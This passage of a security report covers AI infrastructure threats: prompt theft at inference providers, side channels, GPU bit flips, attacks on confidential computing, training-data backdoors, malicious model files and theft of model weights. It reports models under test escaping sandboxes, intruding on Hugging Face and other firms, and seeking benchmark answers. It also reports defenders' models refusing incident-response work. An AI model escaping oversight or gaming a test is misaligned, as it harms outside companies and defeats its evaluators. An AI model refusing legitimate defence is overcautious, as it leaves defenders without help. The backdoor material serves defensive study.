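Customers who buy access through a reseller may not know which company runs the model. OpenRouter, for example, takes requests through one API and passes them to many hosting firms. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, describes how researchers at the industrial security company Dragos tested what happens to prompts along the way. Between July and November, they sent AI services about two million prompts, each containing a unique web link and fake credentials for an empty Amazon cloud account. No one had any other way to learn these links and credentials, so any use of one meant somebody had read the prompt.

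The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that researchers found intruders inside three hosting firms, none of which knew about the intrusions. The earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest, the thief copied every test request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. Some of those requests had failed before a model processed them, which suggests that the thief was copying traffic as it entered the firm's network. Customers' prompts passed through the same systems, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the thief copied those too.

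Some of the stolen prompts carried a "zero data retention" flag, which is supposed to mean the provider never stores them. The flag can't stop an intruder who copies requests as they arrive. Other recipients ignored it without any break-in. A Chinese AI laboratory that Dragos does not name fetched the secret links planted in about two-thirds of the test requests marked for no retention or no data collection. In another case, someone posted a planted link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

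OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution. It found no breach of its own systems. As of 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the three providers, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) on the news site anoni.net. They may not be the three firms in which Dragos found intruders.

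#### Short-lived credentials and other limits on access

A credential that expires after an hour is worth much less to a reseller than one that lasts for years. The thieves in Read and McCarthy's case waited four days before using their key in bulk, and by then a one-hour key would have expired. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes what happened when nobody revoked a leaked master key for LiteLLM, gateway software that connects applications to many models. Attackers used the key to steal tokens for the project's code repository and then published a malicious release of the software.

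But the thieves tested their stolen keys within 30 minutes, fast enough to use a credential that expires after an hour. They may also use it to create a longer-lasting one. The intruder who found Dragos's planted Amazon keys tried to create new API keys and add new users. Short-lived credentials therefore also need narrow permissions, so that a key for running a model cannot create other keys. A spending cap limits the bill if the other defenses fail, but it may cut off genuine customers on a busy day.

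Marc David recommends that companies restrict every key they give a supplier to particular data and networks, send as little data as possible, and practise cutting a supplier off quickly. Fireworks did not notify Uber of the misuse until three days after discovering it, so Uber did not cut its connection until then. Planted secrets like those of Dragos can shorten this delay, and OpenRouter is adapting the method for continuous testing. But planted secrets reveal only thieves who try to use them, so a competitor who quietly reads prompts would never trigger one.

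### Leaks between tenants

A customer who shares hardware with the retailer may be able to learn about the retailer without a stolen password, for instance by timing replies from a shared cache. The operator can prevent this by including the customer's identity in the label of each cached block, so that a request never matches another customer's text. vLLM offers this as an option. The server then has to process common prompt openings separately for every customer, which takes time and memory. The retailer's shoppers may still share one cache, because the retailer sends all their questions under a single account.

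Someone who can watch network traffic, such as the operator of a café's Wi-Fi, can learn about a conversation with a chat service from the lengths of its encrypted messages. Chat services usually send an answer in small pieces, called tokens, as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words, but the size of each packet still shows roughly how long each token is. In their 2024 paper *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues trained language models to guess text from a sequence of token lengths. They accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's answers and identified the topic of 55%.

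Some providers responded by sending tokens in groups or adding padding. In *Whisper Leak* (November 2025), McDonald and Bar Or tested a narrower attack, in which an observer tries to tell only whether a conversation is about one sensitive topic, such as money laundering. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of packets from 28 models. For many of the models, the classifiers identified 5 to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms, even with an assumed 10,000 unrelated conversations for every relevant one. That would be enough for a government looking for people to investigate.

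In tests, random padding, grouping tokens and inserting fake packets each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it completely. Sending the whole answer at once would hide the timing of the tokens, but the shopper would have to wait for it, and its total length would still be visible.

Memory faults threaten the model's integrity. Repeatedly reading the same row of memory cells can disturb neighbouring rows and flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back, an effect called Rowhammer. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar showed that a program can do this on an NVIDIA A6000, a graphics card with a common type of memory, and produced eight bit flips. A single flip in a weight's exponent, which sets its order of magnitude, cut an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to below 1%. The server would keep running and give wrong answers. In *GPUBreach* (2026), members of the same group flipped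 bits in the tables that control which parts of the card's memory each program can use, and from there took control of the host computer.

The attacker's program has to run on the same card as the victim's. The researchers saw no bit flips on the A100, a data-centre accelerator with a different type of memory. Error-correcting memory repairs single bit flips, but on the A6000 it slowed machine learning by up to 10% and used about 6% of the memory, so an operator might leave it off. A tenant that rents whole accelerators avoids the problem but pays for them even when they are idle. Anyone on the network path can still see packet lengths, even when tenants use separate hardware.

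### What confidential computing protects

Ordinary encryption protects data on disk and on the network, but the computer has to decrypt the data to work on it. An administrator at the retailer's cloud host could in principle read the weights and the shoppers' messages from memory. Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data during processing. The processor runs the workload in an isolated area, encrypts that area's memory with keys that never leave the chip, and blocks even the host's operating system from accessing it. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do this for virtual machines, and NVIDIA offers a confidential mode for its data-centre accelerators from the H100 on.

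A dishonest host could falsely claim that the protection is in place, so the customer checks it through a process called attestation. When the workload starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software and its settings, then signs the fingerprint with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer sends the key that decrypts its weights only if this fingerprint matches the one it expects.

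A valid attestation proves that particular software started on a genuine chip with the protection switched on, but that software could still have bugs. If the retailer ran a server with the ShadowMQ flaw inside the protected area, an attacker who exploited the flaw would run code there too, with access to the decrypted weights. Attestation also doesn't prove where the chip is, and it can't detect a stolen API key, because requests made with one look legitimate.

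Attestation could help with a problem that Zhou and colleagues found no framework to address, because a provider could use it to prove which model it is running. This works only if the fingerprint covers the weights as well as the software and the customer knows the correct fingerprint.

In 2025 three groups of researchers defeated these protections with cheap devices that they placed between the processor and its memory.

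| Attack | Cost of the device | Memory | Protections defeated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected data on Intel; false attestation on AMD |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Theft of the key that signs attestations |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Theft of signing keys from current servers |

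SGX is an older Intel technology that protects individual programs. The attacks exploit how these chips encrypt memory. To save time and space, the chips always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so an eavesdropper can recognise repeated values and gradually work out secrets. TEE.fail mattered most for AI because it also used stolen signing keys to undermine NVIDIA's confidential mode. Customers rely on the processor's attestation to know that the accelerator is attached to a protected machine, and someone with a stolen key can make an unprotected machine look protected until the manufacturer revokes the key.

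Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind outside what their products are meant to stop. This is fair if the threat is a network intruder or a remote administrator. It is less reassuring for a customer who bought confidential computing to avoid trusting the host, because the host's staff have physical access to the servers. The retailer would still have to rely on locked rooms, cameras and background checks at the data centre.

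### AI models that broke out of tests

In July 2026 Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, detected an intrusion into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the entire intrusion and accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets.

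The agent came from OpenAI. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) explains that OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. The models got past the barriers around the test, reached the public internet, and entered Hugging Face and customers' systems at other AI infrastructure companies. OpenAI later found that more organisations were affected than it had first reported.

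According to Fortune (2026), the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to ExploitGym, the benchmark they were taking. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what had happened, and began working with two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026).

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the test to the internet, so the models had no barrier to get past. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic judged that the models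 had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had also confirmed intrusions into real companies by models under test.

In security terms, these cases are failures of isolation. Researchers will argue about what they show about the models' aims, but the outside companies would have suffered the same intrusion whatever the reason for it. The cases also don't fit the usual categories of attacker, because nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic wanted to break into anything.

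The main control is to block all outgoing connections from a test environment by default, at a point the model under test cannot change. Testers should verify the block from inside the environment before each run, a check that might have exposed Anthropic's mistake. They should also keep working credentials out of the environment and monitor the run from a separate system that can stop it.

Complete isolation is difficult because realistic tests often need outside software or a model that runs on another network. Each permitted connection is a possible way out, and a test of hacking ability can lead the model to look for one. OpenAI's case shows that a barrier that contained earlier models may not contain the next. Testing on machines with no physical link to the internet would be safer, but large models need racks of accelerators that few developers can set aside for testing.

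### Is ordinary security enough?

Many of these incidents would be familiar to a security engineer who had never worked with AI. Python's documentation has long warned against unpickling untrusted data. Leaked keys that nobody revoked and suppliers with too much access are old problems. The more unusual attacks also have precedents. Researchers showed in 2001 that the timing of encrypted keystrokes reveals information about a password, and others described Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory in 2014. These precedents suggest that ordinary security, properly applied, would meet many of the needs of AI infrastructure, though not necessarily all of them.

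The incidents of October and November 2026 support much of this claim. Keys with narrower permissions would have reduced Uber's and Cursor's losses, and spending limits would have stopped the 800,000 calls early. None of the losses reported at Fireworks required an attack on a model. A company should narrow its keys' permissions and set spending limits before it buys confidential computing.

But ordinary security practice leads to the wrong priorities in some places. A conventional company may treat its application logs as low-value data and share them freely with suppliers, but an AI system's logs contain whatever people and agents have written, including passwords, as Cursor discovered. A memory fault often crashes a conventional server, and somebody notices. A damaged model can keep giving plausible answers, so the retailer would have to test it with questions whose answers are already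 known. Operators also share caches and stream answers because this makes expensive models faster and cheaper, so separating tenants costs more than it would on an ordinary website.

AI security differs most from conventional security in testing. Security researchers have run malware in sealed environments for decades, but malware does what its author wrote. A capable model can try one approach after another, including some the testers never considered, and the testers want it to do so. They therefore need stronger isolation than they would for malware, and they need to reassess it with every new model.

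Fortune reports that Hugging Face's defenders first tried to fight the intrusion with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but safety guardrails caused the models to refuse much of the work. The team then switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. An ordinary incident plan would not cover this problem, so a company that plans to rely on AI during an attack should find out beforehand which models will analyse malicious code.

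## Poisoned training data and tampered model files

An attacker can also corrupt a model before the retailer starts running it. Poisoning means adding harmful examples to the training data, so that the developer's own training produces a model that misbehaves. An attacker can instead alter the weights of a finished model. In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, the company Mithril Security edited an open language model to give a false answer to one question, then uploaded it under a name one letter away from the real developer's. A model file or software package can also carry malicious code that attacks the computer that loads it, and the model's answers may stay the same.

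Detecting these attacks requires different checks. Comparing a downloaded file with the developer's original would reveal altered weights, but not poisoned data, because the original was trained on the same data. Scanning the file for malicious code would not reveal either problem.

### How a model learns a backdoor

Suppose the retailer's fraud classifier blocks any order that scores above zero. The score is the order's value in hundreds of dollars, plus 5 if the billing and delivery addresses differ, minus 6. A $400 order with different addresses scores 4 + 5 − 6 = 3, so the classifier blocks it.

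The classifier also checks the delivery note for certain phrases, including "leave by the blue gate", which no real customer has ever written. This phrase has its own weight, *w*, which starts at zero. After each training example, a standard method changes *w* in proportion to

(correct label − predicted probability of fraud) × (1 if the phrase is present, 0 if not).

For ordinary orders the last factor is 0, so they never change *w*. An attacker places 50 orders that look fraudulent and include the phrase, but pays for them honestly, so the retailer labels them 0, for legitimate. A score of 3 corresponds to a fraud probability of about 0.95, so the first of these orders changes *w* in proportion to 0 − 0.95, which lowers it. Further training lowers *w* until the classifier accepts such orders, perhaps at *w* = −8.

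The attacker can then use a stolen card for a $400 order and add the phrase. The score is 3 − 8 = −5, so the order is approved. Orders without the phrase score almost the same as before, so testing on ordinary orders wouldn't reveal the problem. Adding another million ordinary orders to the training data wouldn't change *w* either. A language model is much more complicated because many behaviours share the same weights, but the example suggests why the number of poisoned examples might matter more than their share of the data.

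### Poisoning language models

A language model does most of its learning in pretraining, when it is trained to predict text from a huge collection of documents, mostly web pages. Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of this collection, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. If so, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens.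 The documents were meant to make a model write gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were too few. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 indicates noticeably degraded text, and the trigger raised it by more than 200.

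They also taught a partly trained public model, Pythia, to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor.

A backdoor that makes a model output gibberish is mostly a nuisance. One that makes it comply with harmful requests would be worse, but Souly and colleagues implanted that kind only during fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training, where an attacker would need access to the developer's own data. They did not test whether pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, or whether complex behaviours need more documents, so the 250 documents they used cannot be assumed to be enough for every backdoor.

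#### Getting planted text into the data

Developers filter web text before training on it, so much of what an attacker plants never reaches the model. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that text planted in comments on other people's websites would get through. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4%. When they replaced these comments with planted text, 71.9% of it survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13%, or one success in 750 attempts.

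An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which automated posting makes feasible. The real number could be higher, because Graf and colleagues simulated the comments without testing whether spam protection would block them. They also used the filters of only one open project. Advertisements would not work for the attacker, because their text does not appear in the version of a page that Common Crawl saves.

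#### A backdoor that runs commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took up two of the questions from 2025. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, pretrained three models on it, and turned each into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. All later training used clean data. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a program from the attacker's address and run it.

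One trigger was a rare string of punctuation, which the attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a targeted company's computers. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries, so the rate for a single try is lower.

| Model size | File path containing "anthropic" | Rare string |
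|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The most effective poison was ordinary prose that stated the rule as a fact, such as a note on a software change. Fake conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger reached only 3.2% in the largest model with the file-path trigger. The prose would also be harder for filters to recognise.

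The attack needed far more documents than the gibberish attack. The 0.1% share is about 500,000 documents, and at the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to post comments on nearly 400 million pages. With 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Hu and colleagues did not test the more effective file-path trigger with fewer documents, so nobody knows how few it would need.

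The 2026 studies also differ on how model size affects vulnerability. Graf and colleagues trained models on planted text that favoured one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept under 15%. In the agent study, larger models were more vulnerable, possibly because the brand preference had no trigger, so fine-tuning could act on it directly. Clean examples without a trigger, like the ordinary orders in the fraud example, may leave a backdoor intact. But the studies also used different model sizes and training methods, and neither tested a model anywhere near the size of the leading commercial ones.

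General benchmarks would not expose the agent's backdoor, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on them after pretraining, against 58.3% for the clean one. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what the agent does, for instance by requiring human approval before it runs a downloaded program. This could stop the attack even if nobody knew the trigger.

### Model files that run code

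PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, saves and loads models with pickle by default, according to its documentation page *Serialization semantics*. Pickle is also the format behind the ShadowMQ flaws in inference servers. In a malicious model file, one instruction fetches the Python function that runs operating-system commands, and another calls it with a command the attacker chose. The command runs as soon as someone loads the file, and the model may work normally afterwards.

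*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 9.3% of them, including models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

Hugging Face developed Safetensors, a weights-only format, to prevent model files from running malicious code when they are loaded. Each file contains a header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* compares the header to a table of contents. The format has no instructions for the loader to execute, but it preserves every weight exactly, including those that produce a backdoor. Some models also come with separate Python files, which can still be malicious.

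PyTorch also has a `weights_only` setting, which, unlike a weights-only format, still reads pickle files but allows only a short list of functions. This blocks the simple attack, but only a loader without bugs is safe. GitHub (2025) published a critical advisory about a way to run code despite the setting in versions up to 2.5.1. GCVE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes another flaw, which PyTorch fixed in version 2.10.0. Restricted loaders can also reject harmless files, and one called PickleBall failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models in its developers' evaluation.

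#### What file scanners miss

Scanners look for dangerous instructions without loading the model. Qin and colleagues compared three existing scanners with their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The error rates below cover only the files each scanner could read.

| Scanner | Files it could read | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
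| PickleScan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% |

Scanners sometimes fail because they unpack files differently from the software that will load them. Seven test files exploited this difference to hide pickle data, and none of the three older scanners could read them. Another trick uses pickle's ability to refer to a function by number. The file first changes the table where Python looks up these numbers, so that a harmless-looking number leads to the command-running function. ModelScan passed both files that used this trick. NVD's *CVE-2025-10155* records a simpler gap in PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses. In versions up to 0.0.30, an attacker could get a malicious pickle file past the scanner by giving the file a PyTorch extension.

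False alarms are common because harmless models sometimes use the same functions as attacks. DITTO traces how a model file would use each suspicious function and asks a language model to judge the purpose. Its results depend on which language model it uses, and with GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 malicious files. DITTO's developers also assembled the test collection, so it might perform worse on other attacks. All four scanners look for harmful code and do not check for backdoors in the weights.

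### The LiteLLM compromise

Malicious code can also arrive in the software around a model. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of the LiteLLM gateway on PyPI, the public registry from which Python developers install packages.

*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives the maintainers' account of the LiteLLM attack. LiteLLM's build system ran a security scanner called Trivy without specifying a version, and it picked up a compromised one. All the build steps shared one environment, which held long-lived passwords for publishing releases. The maintainers believe that the attackers used the scanner to steal these passwords and then uploaded their own versions of LiteLLM. The attackers never changed LiteLLM's main source code, so reviewing it would not have revealed the tampering.

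LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malicious versions searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address resembling LiteLLM's. Users of the official Docker image, a ready-made package of the software, were not affected because its build specifies the exact version of each dependency.

The maintainers say the exposure lasted about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and over 119,000 downloads. The longer figure fits the download count better, because at the normal rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, 40 minutes would yield only 68,000 installations of all versions combined.

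PyPI advises developers to use lock files, which record the exact version and fingerprint of each package, and to avoid packages published in the last few days. A three-day wait would have avoided both malicious versions, but it can delay urgent repairs, such as the patch for LMDeploy, so some update tools skip the wait for security fixes.

### Signing a model

A digital signature lets the retailer check who released a model and whether anyone has changed it since. The process has four steps:

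1. The developer runs each model file through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint. Changing even one weight in the file changes the fingerprint.
2. The developer lists the file names and fingerprints, hashes the list, and signs that hash with a private key.
3. The developer publishes the list and signature alongside the model.
4. Before loading the model, the retailer computes the fingerprints of its own copy, compares them with the list, and checks the signature with the developer's public key. If anything fails to match, it does not load the model.

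The last check has to come before loading, because malicious code in a pickle file would already have run by the time a later check failed.

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool for signing models of any format or size. Developers can use their own keys or Sigstore, a service that ties signatures to an identity such as an email account. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows how the person checking a model specifies whose signature to expect, which matters because an impostor can sign a tampered model with a valid signature of their own. Google (2023) argued that signing would expose attacks like PoisonGPT, since the altered model would either fail the check or lead back to the attacker.

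A valid signature proves that the files haven't changed since someone with the expected key or account signed them, but the model may still contain a backdoor. If a developer unknowingly trained the model on poisoned documents and then signed it, every signature check would succeed. Someone who stole the signing key could also produce valid signatures. If LiteLLM had kept such a key in its shared build environment, the attackers might have signed their malicious versions.

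### Provenance records and bills of materials

A provenance record describes how someone made a file. At the end of a training run, the build system can record the fingerprints of the training data, the code, any base model and the finished weights, then sign the record. The retailer checks the signature, confirms that its copy of the weights matches the recorded fingerprint, and checks that the record came from the build system it expected. Google recommends SLSA, a specification for such records, because a signature alone doesn't provide all the information someone might need about a model.

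Such a record would have helped LiteLLM's users. The malicious versions bypassed the project's normal build process, so anyone who required a record from that process could have rejected them. LiteLLM has since adopted PyPI's system of short-lived publishing credentials, which also supports these records.

If the build system is trustworthy, a provenance record proves which inputs went into a model, but it can't prove that they were clean. The fingerprint of a web crawl confirms that the developer used that crawl, along with any poisoned comments in it. If someone later discovers the poison, investigators can use the record to identify every model they need to check.

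A bill of materials lists a product's components and their versions. For an AI system, these can include software packages, datasets and the base model. The build system generates this list, the supplier signs it, and the customer compares it with security advisories. A retailer with an up-to-date list could have searched it for the two malicious versions of LiteLLM, including copies that another package had installed automatically.

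The signature proves who issued the list and that nobody has changed it, but not that the list is complete or that the components are safe. A list might name SGLang, for example, without recording the code its developers copied from vLLM.

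## Theft of model weights

Signatures and scanners protect a company that downloads someone else's model. The developer that trained the model worries instead about weight theft, the copying of its weight files without permission.

### Why thieves want the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights gets a trained model without paying to train it. The thief still needs computers to run the model and a description of its architecture (how its layers fit together), but may be able to work this out from the weights. RAND estimated that running a model of this kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

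A company can cancel a stolen password, but it can't cancel a stolen copy of its model's weights. The original files stay in place, so the company may not notice the theft.

The owner also can't monitor or restrict how people use a stolen model, because the filters, rate limits and logs all run on the owner's servers. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, notes that people can run openly released weights on their own machines, which makes misuse harder to monitor. The same is true of stolen weights. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry task force on weight security, says in the talk *Security* that a thief can also remove the model's safety training.

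RAND chose to study weights partly because they are easier to protect than a developer's other secrets. An engineer can memorise an architecture, and many colleagues need to know it. Training data often comes from the public web. The weights of a leading model, however, take up terabytes, and most staff only need to run the model. A developer can therefore keep a few copies on guarded servers and give researchers software that runs the model without letting them copy the weights.

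### RAND's attack routes and security levels

RAND lists 38 ways to get closer to the weights, which it calls attack vectors, in nine categories.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in software that nobody has updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a backdoor in the login software |
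| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a forgotten copy with weaker protection |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Tampering with a machine-learning library |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reading signals that leak from the equipment |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planting a device, or an armed break-in |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Breaking into a supplier that holds the information |
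| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee, or getting an agent hired |

RAND included an attack vector if it found evidence that someone had used it, if most of the experts who commented considered it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. The evidence mostly comes from attacks on other kinds of systems, because few thefts of model weights are known.

The report divides attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

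| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Software updates, multifactor login, restricted access with logs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, guarded data centres, outside security tests |
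| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Software that makes copying hard, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output rate, confidential computing, four layers |
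| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, formally verified hardware, eight layers |

RAND words the goal of SL5 more cautiously than the others. Systems at the lower levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a developer at that level.

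A developer has to cover all nine categories at its chosen level. If the retailer spent heavily on securing its servers while an engineer kept a copy of the adapted weights on a laptop, a thief would target the laptop.

#### How far the levels rest on judgement

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, and most of the others came from government security and the security industry. The experts estimated how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND showed them draft scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops where they could argue with one another.

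The published scores represent what RAND calls a "center of mass" of expert opinion. They are not true averages, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to comment first on draft scores they thought were wrong. A mistaken draft score could therefore have survived in an area that few of them knew.

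The scores are also based on an average technology company at SL1, so they don't measure the chance of stealing weights from a leading AI developer. RAND used them to place each security measure at the lowest level where attackers could feasibly use the vector it counters, then adjusted the placements with the experts. Nobody has tested the levels by sending a team with OC4 resources against an SL4 site.

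The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some believed that SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a number in the low tens. RAND suspects that its estimates understate the threat from states, because most state operations never become public.

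### Secrets that fit in a conversation

A rival might prefer to learn how a developer trains its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended RAND's method to this know-how. An algorithmic insight is a technique that materially improves AI systems, such as a better architecture or a cheaper way to train. From 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

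Stolen weights are useful immediately, but they give the thief only one model. A stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the computers, data and engineers to use it. A thief who lacks these could sell the insight to someone who has them.

Know-how is harder to contain because a new training method may exist in code, design documents, chat messages and the heads of everyone who worked on it. Some of the most valuable insights are also so short that a limit on outgoing data would not stop them from leaking. Workshop participants told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that the attention mechanism, the basis of modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

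The 2026 list has 44 vectors in the same nine categories. Six are specific to insights:

- surveillance from outside the building
- surveillance from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- drawing information out of people in conversation
- former employees
- poisoning training data so that a model leaks what it knows

The evidence is again expert opinion, this time from 20 people. They gave yes-or-no judgements, which the researchers combined into a five-point scale. The experts were most worried about human sources, including employees who give something away without meaning to.

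Five insight security levels correspond to the same five classes of attacker. The main principle is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the knowledge their job requires. At the second level, staff informally limit sensitive work to the teams that need it. The third level adds formal compartments and bans personal devices for AI research. The fourth adds shielded rooms, strict travel policies and a ban on AI coding assistants hosted elsewhere. At the fifth, nobody works remotely on protected insights, nobody belongs to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and staff might live on site.

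These rules would hinder a research laboratory, where people often make progress by combining ideas from different teams. Participants from intelligence mostly considered the physical measures essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the cost. A developer can protect its weights and insights at different levels, for example weights at the fourth and insights at the second.

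### Leaks and thefts on record

In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language models to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted the weights on an internet forum, and copies spread beyond Meta's control. The leak did not require a break-in because Meta had given the files to many outsiders. RAND counts LLaMA as the only clear case of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time.

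The second case, which RAND qualifies with "arguably", is a model from the French company Mistral that appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. In both cases the weights leaked through people the developer had allowed to have them, so better server security at Meta or Mistral would have made no difference.

The best-known prosecution concerns designs rather than model weights. Thiergart mentions a Google engineer who left with over 500 documents on chip design. US prosecutors charged the engineer, Linwei Ding, in 2024, and a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. According to the indictment, Ding pasted material from Google's files into a notes program on a work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Documents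 like these are tiny compared with a model, so a control that detects terabytes leaving the network would have missed them.

The intruders at Fireworks AI in October 2026 took what the company called "incomplete models", which may or may not have been usable. None of these cases shows an outsider breaking into a leading developer and stealing a complete, secret model. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a careful thief would copy the model, leave the original in place and tell no one.

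### Limiting how fast data can leave

The size of the weights gives the defender an advantage. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. The file is then 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits. If the network lets out at most 100 megabits per second, the transfer takes

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 80,000 seconds,

or about 22 hours. At 1 megabit per second it takes about 93 days. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing bandwidth from the systems that hold its weights, and RAND includes hardware-enforced limits in SL4.

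The calculation assumes that the thief uses the whole allowance without interruption and sends the file uncompressed over a single connection. But the thief can halve the amount of data to send by storing each parameter in half a byte instead of one, although this makes the model slightly worse. If the limit applies to each connection separately, the thief can also send different parts of the file over several connections at once.

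| What the thief sends | At 100 Mbit/s per channel | At 1 Mbit/s per channel |
|---|---|---|
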